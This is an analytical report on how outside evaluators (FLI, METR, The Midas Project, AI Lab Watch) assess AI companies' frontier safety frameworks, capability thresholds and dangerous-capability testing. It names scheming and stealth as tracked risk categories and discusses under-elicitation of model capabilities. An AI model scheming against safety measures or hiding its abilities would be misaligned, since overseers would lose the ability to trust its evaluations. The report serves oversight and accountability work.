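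FLI then converts the letters to numbers on the US university scale. An A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0, with 0.3 added for a plus and subtracted for a minus. FLI averages the reviewers' numbers to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get its overall score.

The published grades fit a rule that rounds each score down to the nearest grade value. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- begins at 2.7. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the scorecard lists it as a C, although FLI calls it a C+ in the accompanying text. OpenAI got a C+ in December 2025, when its score was 0.03 points higher, at 2.31.

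### Where thresholds fit in

The index covers thresholds in its safety frameworks domain, whose four indicators match SaferAI's four dimensions. Under "Risk Analysis and Evaluation", FLI asks whether a company has set a risk tolerance and turned it into measurable criteria. FLI looks for the same if-then pairs as SaferAI and argues that companies without them will make ad hoc decisions under pressure.

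The reviewers grade the domain as a whole, so the indicator covering thresholds and risk tolerance has no grade of its own. If a reviewer weighted the domain's four indicators equally, this one would make up a quarter of the domain grade and about 4% of the overall grade. But a reviewer may give it much more weight, or almost none.

FLI's grading scale gives thresholds some prominence. A framework deserves a B if it covers the main risks "with defined thresholds and oversight" and has only minor gaps, and a C if it outlines risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance. Neither description requires a test, so a company could fit the description of a B by defining its thresholds clearly in words, without naming an evaluation or a pass mark.

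Alongside the companies' policies, FLI gave the reviewers a summary of a stricter standard, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, with safety margins. It also summarised state laws, including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they define thresholds and assess whether a model has crossed them. FLI told the reviewers that this material was context and not an official rubric.

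### Evidence on three companies' thresholds

FLI splits the evidence for the indicator into two rows, "Setting a Risk Tolerance" and "Operationalizing Risk Tolerance". The second row covers most of what links a threshold to a test.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, from March 2026, covers systemic risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which FLI read in the April 2026 version, Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for more extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. Both severity levels are fairly clear, but the acceptable probability is not. Anthropic writes that whether it accepts a remaining risk depends on the scale and probability of the harm.

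The compliance framework has two tiers in each of four areas. In cybersecurity, for instance, the lower tier is meaningful assistance to an attacker and the higher is a fully autonomous operation. In chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the tiers separate help with known weapons from help with new ones. FLI classes all of these thresholds as qualitative, and notes that Anthropic links them to the safety arguments it must then make. The scaling policy shares the compliance framework's thresholds for weapons and for sabotage by the model, but leaves out cyberattacks and manipulation. Its threshold for automated AI research has a separate working definition that combines qualitative and quantitative requirements. To know when Anthropic would consider a threshold crossed, a reader must therefore first establish which document applies.

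FLI counts one qualitative indicator for each of OpenAI's capability levels in each risk area. The exception is the Critical level for AI self-improvement, which has a partly quantitative baseline. FLI finds that OpenAI does not clearly map these indicators to specific evaluations or numerical thresholds.

Google DeepMind uses two kinds of capability threshold. A Critical Capability Level (CCL) marks a risk of severe harm, and a Tracked Capability Level marks a risk of significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind does not define either level of harm in detail. The April 2026 framework has five CCLs, covering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and the acceleration and automation of AI research. It has two Tracked Capability Levels, one for weapons and one for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation.

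Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds slightly below the CCLs. A model that reaches one may reach the CCL before the next round of assessment, and the company runs "early warning evaluations" to detect this. When a model reaches a CCL, the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. FLI still describes the framework as qualitative because it gives no figures for the CCLs.

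Other rows in the evidence sheets cover the rest of the link, including timing and decision-making.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of thresholds | Qualitative, with a partly quantitative definition for automated research | Qualitative, with a partly quantitative Critical level for self-improvement | Qualitative throughout |
| Timing of assessment | Risk reports every three to six months | Tests on every covered model before deployment | New assessment after a meaningful gain in capability |
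| Decision-maker | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate governance function", with no single body named |
| Outside audit | Review of procedural compliance about once a year | Independent audits of security controls | None described |

Anthropic's annual review is the closest of these to an outside check on thresholds, but it covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote a risk report on time without having to ask whether the tests in it could have detected that a model had crossed a threshold.

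### The framework grades and the panel's advice

Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The table compares these grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). It also lists the grades for risk assessment, the domain that covers testing.

| Company | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
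|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ | D | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | F | – | F |

A grade in the frameworks column may have little to do with thresholds. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, at the bottom of the column, have not published frameworks, so they have no thresholds to assess. According to FLI, they could gain credit only for signing general safety commitments, and the reviewers raised Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's grades slightly for having dedicated safety teams. That put both one step below xAI, which has published a framework with numerical thresholds.

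The reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed and praised its definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and threat modelling. They credited Google DeepMind for tying its capability levels to RAND's security levels. They criticised Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause, and OpenAI for allowing itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.

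The reviewers' main complaint about thresholds, according to FLI, is that across the industry they are rarely quantitative, as in earlier editions of the index, so the public has little chance to examine what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The reviewers were also concerned about who applies the thresholds. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind does not make clear which internal body could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement.

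To address these complaints, FLI advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and advises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable and "risk-tiered". FLI does not define "risk-tiered", but OpenAI already has two capability levels, so FLI presumably wants tiers that reflect how much risk each level brings. It also advises OpenAI to make its thresholds enforceable from outside, promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses one, and remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group.

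Making a threshold measurable is arguably the better goal. A company can describe a threshold in words and still make it measurable by naming a test and a pass mark. A figure alone may not help, as OpenAI's self-improvement threshold shows. FLI gives no example of a threshold that would satisfy its recommendation, so a company could nominally follow the advice without committing to a test.

### Grades for the testing itself

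In the risk assessment domain, FLI grades companies on how they tested their current flagship models, not on what they promise to do. The six indicators cover dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, controlled trials of how much a model helps people, independent review, external testing before release, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, but FLI ranks OpenAI first because of its broader set of evaluations and its use of external testers.

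The evidence for this domain includes some details that the frameworks omit. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in biology. FLI records that OpenAI did not rate it Critical because it stayed under predetermined numerical thresholds on the tests most relevant to that level, which covered autonomous laboratory and design work. OpenAI also published human scores for comparison. On TroubleshootingBench, which has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates was 36.4%. So OpenAI does link thresholds to tests for a particular model, although its framework allows it to change them for the next one.

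Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but after additional testing the company concluded that it had not reached the critical capability level (CCL). To test the model's ability to do AI research, the company used RE-Bench, a benchmark whose tasks each take a human engineer several hours. It left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access, and the model's average score on the rest stayed below the alert threshold. To test manipulation, the company ran a study with human participants. The model raised the odds of a change in belief to at most 3.6 times those of a comparison without AI, which was the same as for the previous model and below the alert threshold.

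Google DeepMind's thresholds look more closely tied to tests in these results than in its framework, at least at the first stage, where a benchmark score can trigger an alert. The company then uses expert judgement to decide whether the model has reached the CCL itself, and FLI records no pass mark for that decision. Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro against an older set of CCLs, including two for "instrumental reasoning" that do not appear in FLI's account of the April 2026 framework, so readers cannot simply match each test to a current threshold.

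Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.7 model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, and it gave two reasons. First, it measures how fast its models' capabilities are rising, using its own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and it had not observed a sustained doubling of the pace. Second, its Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic also tested the model's ability to do research tasks, but according to FLI it did not use those tests for the decision.

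There may be good reasons for this choice. A model can do well on short research tasks and still be unable to run a project, and an actual increase in the pace of progress is closer to what worries Anthropic. But the pace increases only after models start contributing, so it is a late signal. The officer's impression is available earlier, but outsiders can't check it.

Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied its stronger protections anyway. It decided that the model was below the threshold for new weapons. Eleven expert red-teamers, nine in biology and two in chemistry, had found the model good at combining published research but weak at novel approaches. The model also did worse than Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, on two biological design tasks. That comparison is evidence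 about the threshold only if Anthropic has established whether Mythos Preview crosses it.

The reviewers were most critical of what companies had not done. No company ran a controlled trial with human participants on the flagship model that FLI examined. Such trials are the most direct test of a biology threshold like OpenAI's, which depends on how much the model increases what a person can do. Anthropic had run trials on its earlier Opus 4.6, and Panoplia Laboratories had tested several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a trial where novices attempted laboratory work. FLI found no mention of a randomised trial from OpenAI since the GPT-5 system card. If an older model gave people substantial help, a newer and stronger one probably does too. A reassuring result for an older model soon loses its value, however, because a newer model may give more help.

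FLI also looked for independent experts who had checked a company's own evaluations and its interpretation of them, and found none at any of the nine companies. Companies let outsiders run their own tests before release. OpenAI worked with the widest range of testers, including government institutes in the UK and the US, and gave them access for at most two to three weeks. But OpenAI told FLI that external testing ended only after broad internal use of the model, and that it has the final say on what its system cards include about the results. FLI's summary states that only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests relate to internal use, but FLI's evidence sheet records that Meta completed external tests before broad internal use.

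### What an averaged grade can show

The Index grades thresholds and tests in separate domains. Reviewers judge whether thresholds are well defined in the frameworks domain, and whether tests are valid and thorough in the risk assessment domain. Neither grading scale mentions whether the tests can show that a model has reached a threshold, so a company could do well in both domains with clear thresholds and excellent tests that have little to do with each other.

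Reviewers can also choose their own weights, which adds to the difficulty. In an invented example, two reviewers both give a company's thresholds and risk tolerance a D and the other three parts of its framework a B. The first reviewer weights the four parts equally and arrives at 2.5, a C+, while the second gives thresholds and risk tolerance 70% of the weight and arrives at 1.6, a D+. Someone who saw only the two results would think the reviewers disagreed about the company, when they disagree only about how much each part of a framework matters.

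Outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed, because FLI keeps individual grades confidential. A company that gets a C from all four reviewers would receive the same published letter as one that gets two A's and two F's, since both average 2.0. Confidentiality probably makes it easier for reviewers to be frank about companies they may work with. FLI does quote from their comments, but it doesn't name the reviewers or say how many agreed.

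Small differences between letter grades therefore mean little. If the rounding rule for overall scores also applies to domains, the scores behind Anthropic's B- and OpenAI's C+ for safety frameworks could be almost equal or nearly 0.7 points apart. Grades may also change between editions because of the panel, since Trager joined it and reviewers can change their weights. Larger gaps are more reliable. Only a very unusual weighting would put Mistral, which has no framework, above Anthropic.

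The overall grade is a worse guide to thresholds than the domain grades because it includes matters such as privacy, military work, whether a company answered FLI's survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The scores also don't certify how safely individual models perform in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

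Expert reviewers can recognise problems that no criterion on a checklist covers, such as a threshold that is specific but badly chosen, or a careful policy weakened by executives' power to override it. The panel makes some use of this freedom in its written advice, which is more consistent than its grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta received four different grades for their frameworks, but FLI gave all four a version of the same instruction about their thresholds.

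FLI could show how the panel views thresholds by asking reviewers to grade each of the four framework indicators and publishing four averages instead of one. Individual grades would remain as confidential as they are now. FLI published percentages for individual criteria in July 2025, but the Summer 2026 evidence sheets contain only descriptions.

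## Comparisons without scores: METR's common elements and the Seoul commitment tracker

METR compares frameworks without scoring them. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements* lists which of the twelve frameworks scored by SaferAI contain each of nine elements, and quotes the relevant passages. METR calls the exercise "descriptive, not prescriptive". It also warns that a company whose framework appears to lack an element is not necessarily breaking the new laws, since METR may have overlooked a passage or the company may keep separate compliance documents.

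The nine elements are capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, full elicitation, the timing and frequency of evaluations, accountability, and policy updates. METR chose them in 2024, when only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks, by looking for themes that the three shared. It later compared nine more companies against largely the same list. SaferAI instead started from the practices of older industries. Under METR's approach, a practice that the early frameworks left out, or that only one of them contained, could not become a common element.

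### Counts for thresholds, testing and halting

Five of the nine elements bear on thresholds and the testing behind them.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 of 12 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
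| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all five. Cohere has none, and METR notes that Cohere's framework focuses on risks to the businesses that use its models.

A company needs very little text to be counted as having an element. NVIDIA is counted as having a condition for halting development because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Naver is counted as having one for halting deployment because it writes that, in theory, some special-purpose systems may need guardrails and should then not be deployed. Neither company has a capability threshold, so neither has said what would make a halt necessary.

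Google DeepMind counts as committing to both kinds of halt because of a passage that does not mention stopping. The passage lists circumstances in which the company will treat the risk of going ahead as acceptable. One is that security has reached the recommended level, but Google DeepMind may also "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, or decide that the benefits of releasing the model's weights outweigh the risks. The list begins with "for example", so other circumstances may also qualify, and readers cannot infer when the company would have to stop. Anthropic's entry, from the version of its framework in force at the time, is much firmer. Anthropic said it would pause training if a model in training became as capable as one that requires stronger security, and would not resume until that security was in place.

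The entries on testing are just as uneven. Anthropic commits to testing models without the safety training that could hide their abilities, and to giving them at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. G42 says it may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, a sensible precaution that the other companies' entries lack. In its entry, Amazon mainly promises to run "maximal capability evaluations", without explaining what makes them maximal. On timing, METR credits OpenAI for listing the kinds of release that require testing, whereas SaferAI gave it 0% for frequency, and both are right about the text.

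### Microsoft, Magic and G42 on cyberattacks

The same unevenness affects the capability thresholds themselves. Microsoft, Magic and G42 all count as having them, and all three cover cyberattacks.

Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as a deliberate choice and sets two levels. A model is High if it gives "meaningful uplift" to an attacker of low to medium skill trying to carry out highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. It is Critical if it gives such uplift to a low-skilled attacker looking for major vulnerabilities to exploit, or lets a well-resourced expert develop new strategies against hardened targets. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold does not identify the attacker and refers only to "sufficient uplift" for high-impact attacks that would add to expected harm "at severe scale".

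Microsoft also describes a "leading indicator assessment", which it runs during pre-training, after pre-training, before deployment and at least every six months. A model with frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment, which rates its risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft will deploy a model only if its risk is medium or below after safeguards, but it does not state which results separate medium from high.

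Magic's policy sets a threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. If one of its models exceeds that threshold at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before substantial further development or public release. If the evaluations are not ready, development stops. Magic's engineers report scores above the threshold to the company's leadership and board.

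The rule and its consequence are clear, but the benchmark does not test for danger. A score of 51% shows that a model can program well enough for Magic to start testing it for dangerous abilities. This is a reasonable way for a small company that had not yet trained a frontier model to avoid building expensive tests too early. With its board's approval, Magic may raise the threshold or change the benchmarks if public evidence suggests that more capable models are safe.

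Magic's actual cyber threshold is separate and also contains numbers. A model reaches it if, for example, it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten. A model also reaches it if a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, given three months and $1 million of computing power, would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. These figures make the danger much easier to picture than "meaningful uplift" does. To apply the first one, however, Magic would have to estimate what the work costs with and without the model. It names no test for this, although it does have a test with a pass mark for programming skill.

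G42 lists only two hazardous capabilities. The cyberattack entry covers automating "powerful" offensive operations against "unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. Every target is either secured or unsecured, so that phrase excludes nothing, and the threshold depends on what counts as a powerful operation and as critical damage.

Yet G42, unlike Microsoft and Magic, has a rule for drawing a conclusion about the threshold from a test result. The rule applies when an outside organisation's model has been evaluated and is definitively below the threshold. If G42's model scores lower than that model on the relevant open-source benchmarks, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too.

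The rule saves a smaller developer from repeating a larger one's work, but it has weaknesses. G42 does not name the benchmarks. A lower score is only informative if testers tried as hard to draw out the abilities of G42's model as they did for the other. The presumption also relies on another organisation's verdict, and clear verdicts may become rarer as models improve. OpenAI has treated some models as High because it could not rule the level out, and G42 could not use such a model as a reference. If G42 has no suitable reference model, or if early tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability, it moves on to in-depth evaluations, for which it gives no pass mark.

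### The missing element

None of METR's nine elements covers whether a capability threshold has a named test and a pass mark. METR's November 2024 edition described the thresholds of the first three companies as "defined via results of evaluations run on models under development", but the passages it reproduced do not support this. Anthropic's threshold for weapons, for example, was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, with no evaluation specified. METR noted that the companies give examples of evaluations in their policies or in the reports on their models, but these examples do not define the thresholds.

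A company can therefore have every element in the table without linking them. It can describe a dangerous ability, test its models thoroughly every six months, and promise to stop if a model reaches the threshold, while outsiders still cannot tell which test result would make it stop. On SaferAI's rating for quantitative key risk indicators, Meta scores 0% despite having all five of METR's elements in the table, while Magic lacks two of them and shares the top score of 25%. A count of elements is good evidence that the industry has settled on a common vocabulary, but a poor guide to whether its thresholds could trigger any action.

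METR's excerpts make up for some of this. A reader unsure what "present" means for Amazon can read Amazon's own words on the same page as its competitors', without relying on METR's judgement of their quality. METR, which offers to help developers with their policies, states that listing a framework is not an endorsement.

Two other gaps affect what a threshold means, even when it has a test. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), companies often don't make clear whether they are assessing a model's raw ability or its ability in the hands of a particular kind of attacker. A test with novices is weak evidence of what an expert could do with the model. The paper also objects that most frameworks compare a new model with the AI already available, which can make growing danger look like normal progress.

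Suppose, for example, that a threshold is a gain of 15 percentage points in novices' success rate, and that each new model raises that rate by 5 points. The third model reaches the threshold if testers compare it with what novices could do before the first, but no model ever does if testers compare each one only with its predecessor. OpenAI avoids this problem in biology by always comparing with the tools available in 2021. Amazon measures uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", a baseline that rises whenever someone releases a better public model.

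The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert assessment of the evidence on AI risks, criticizes many frameworks for not explicitly connecting capabilities to their potential impact in the real world. Without that connection, even a precise pass mark for a test may lack a justification.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Seoul Commitment Tracker checks whether each company has kept its Seoul commitments, whereas METR compares companies with one another. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and campaigns for stronger safety practices, runs the tracker. It announced its findings on February 19, 2025, nine days after the deadline for the sixteen original signatories. The tracker also gives letter grades, so it is not strictly an unscored comparison.

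The Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included xAI, Mistral and Meta. Meta had released its framework shortly before the deadline, but The Midas Project did not count publication alone as fulfilling the pledge.

The Midas Project assesses five components of what it calls "red line" policies. Thresholds are part of the Seoul pledge. The Midas Project found every company's thresholds vague and incomplete, naming OpenAI and Microsoft in particular, yet it judged that six companies had fulfilled every component. The standard for thresholds therefore cannot be very demanding, although vague thresholds may have lowered a company's grade. A finding of fulfilment is no evidence that a company has tied its thresholds to tests.

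Counting published frameworks is an even more lenient measure. Eight signatories have no framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that these include all three Chinese signatories. METR's index of frameworks lists six of the eight as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices.

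By this measure Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA kept their promise, although METR finds no capability thresholds in their frameworks. The pledge refers to risk thresholds, which a company could define by something other than capability. Even so, a company can be listed as having published a framework without having described any model capability that would make it change course.

### Frameworks replaced since December 2025

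Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both replaced the frameworks that METR quoted, so METR's excerpts from them are useful for seeing what changed but no longer show what the companies promise. OpenAI was still using the levels in the framework METR quoted as of November 2026.

Of METR's counts, the one for halting development is the most likely to mislead, because a company that weakens its promise to stop is still counted as long as its text keeps some condition for stopping. Axios reports that FLI's reviewers described the weakening of earlier pledges to pause as "moving the goalposts", and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that have done this. Those four are half of the eight companies METR counted, but a new edition might still count eight.

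## Checks of what companies tested and reported: AI Lab Watch and later reviews

METR's comparison of frameworks covers only what companies promise. Checking whether a company applied a threshold sensibly to a particular model requires reading the test results and judging whether they support the company's conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman did this from public documents until September 2025. METR now does it for Anthropic, with access to some of the company's internal evidence.

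### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone. He collected public information on what AI companies were doing to prevent extreme risks and scored the companies on it. In July 2025 the site covered seven companies in seven categories, which he weighted by their importance for safety and by how informative the available criteria were. Anthropic had the highest overall score. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek, which are not in the table below, each scored 5% or less.

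| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing scheming (models secretly working against safety measures) | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
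| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Weighted score | | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Risk assessment had the largest weight and overlaps with the FLI domain of the same name. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to run evaluations and uplift experiments to show whether a model had dangerous capabilities, or how close it was to having them. He also wanted them to prepare ways to check whether models would behave well when the stakes are high.

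He accepted that a developer could use a test easier or cheaper than the hardest possible one, provided its pass mark was low enough that a model would be sure to reach it before the real threshold. If results on the two tests were only loosely related, the developer should set the easier test's pass mark lower.

The overall scores are a poor guide to what companies tested and reported. Anthropic's 27% consists of about 12 points from risk assessment, 9.5 from safety research and 6 from everything else, so a company could have gained several points by publishing more research without changing its tests.

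Stein-Perlman himself wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", and that the scores and weights were largely judgment calls. When he announced a rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked why it had so many numbers if he didn't feel great about them. Another asked what a score of 37%, 50% or 100% would mean. He replied to the first that the numbers conveyed real information and were better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers added that they helped readers find where companies differ most. This is a reasonable defence of the scores as a guide to the evidence, but it doesn't answer the second reader's question about what a given score means.

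In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced that he had stopped maintaining the site, though he might return to it or hand it over. The highest score for risk assessment was still 44%. AI Lab Watch records how companies tested their models up to 2025, and its scores do not apply to current models.

### Whether the results support the claim

Earlier in 2025, Stein-Perlman had started a second website, AI Safety Claims, to examine companies' evaluations for dangerous capabilities one model at a time. As far as he knew, almost nobody else was doing this. He concluded that the reports companies published with their models mostly did not support their claims that the models were safe.

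For each report, he mainly asked whether the company explains how a test result bears on the dangerous capability and whether it states what result would have changed its conclusion. A company can fail both checks even if it ran good tests and published every score. He also looked at how the company had elicited the model's capabilities to get each score.

One example is his analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic concluded that the model could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours, based partly on a subset of RE-Bench, the research engineering benchmark that Google DeepMind also uses. A score of 1 corresponds very roughly to a human expert, and higher scores are possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24, slightly above the 0.21 that Anthropic measured for the previous model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

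METR had already tested the older model on the same subset and got 0.51. That was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's result for the same model, a gap ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the older and newer models. If METR's methods had raised the newer model's score in the same proportion, it would have scored about 0.58. Nobody outside the company could tell whether that would have changed Anthropic's conclusion, because the only reference point Anthropic gave was the human baseline of 1.

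Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, which it said it aimed to reduce. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic should have discussed how much of the gap between the scores came from weaker elicitation. He acknowledged that he had not investigated this and that METR's own way of reporting results was complicated.

He also objected that Anthropic gave the model only one attempt at each task on another software test. Anthropic had previously planned to allow ten attempts and count a single success as a pass, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. When Google DeepMind switched to the more lenient method on its one test of AI research ability, the model's score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

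OpenAI's reports did not explain why its test results placed o3 just below the High threshold and not just above it. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests for o3. The model scored close to the maximum on the first and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. These results do not prove that o3 had crossed the threshold, because written tests do not show how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

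In cybersecurity, OpenAI reasoned that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI did not state what percentage would have been sufficient.

Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Sonnet 4 relied partly on repeated observations that the model was less capable than Opus 4, for which Anthropic could not rule out dangerous biological capabilities. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a model can be weaker than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. Anthropic was still making such comparisons in 2026, this time between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

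A company can also reach the right conclusion about its model from inadequate tests. Meta's models scored low on its hacking tests, so Meta inferred that they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. When other researchers then let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman did not think the model was dangerous, but he argued that Meta's tests could not have shown whether it was.

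He called his examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic comparison. The examples are good evidence that particular arguments failed, but they don't reliably show how often such arguments fail.

Later in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Once a company stops claiming that its model is below a threshold, outsiders need to examine its safeguards more and its capability tests less. Anthropic continued to argue, however, that its models were below the threshold for automated AI research.

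### METR and the survey of sixteen

Anthropic makes this argument in its risk reports, where it periodically estimates how dangerous its models are. According to METR's *Updates*, METR published five reviews of these reports, or of sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. Two concern automated research and development, and both examine a judgement about a threshold.

The first review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), covers Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. By then its models scored near the maximum on most of its autonomy tests, so these tests could no longer show that a model fell short of a capability threshold. According to the review, Anthropic relied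 mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. On paper, this links the threshold to a test fairly completely, since it defines an ability, names a source of evidence and sets a time limit. But the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance of less than 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

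Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected the company to correct the report.

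METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and saw no reason in them to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it had less chance of finding answers that understated the risk. The survey's wording may also have encouraged answers that implied a lower risk. Anthropic told participants that it would use the results to rule a higher capability level in or out, and it put the crucial question under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

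METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what the threshold should cover. AI research could become much faster, and bring many of the dangers Anthropic feared, without being fully automated. For example, people might still choose the direction of the research while AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation, but was uncertain whether this was enough to call the risk low.

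METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion because of other evidence. It had itself evaluated Opus 4.6, and nobody had credibly reported in months of public use that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report.

Much of this criticism depended on private information that Anthropic gave METR, including the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the risk report and some results of its monitoring for faster research. The five changed answers, however, were already public in the model's system card. SaferAI could not have found these faults in the text of the framework, and Stein-Perlman could have found only some of them in the published documents.

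### A threshold at a factor of two

Anthropic has since adopted a more measurable threshold for automated research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR summarises the version in force since July 2026. The threshold is reached when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, not from more computing power or other inputs.

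The August 2026 risk report, the first published after this change, covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. The company rated the risk from automated research as low, but the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) said the company seemed less confident than before because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace.

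*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

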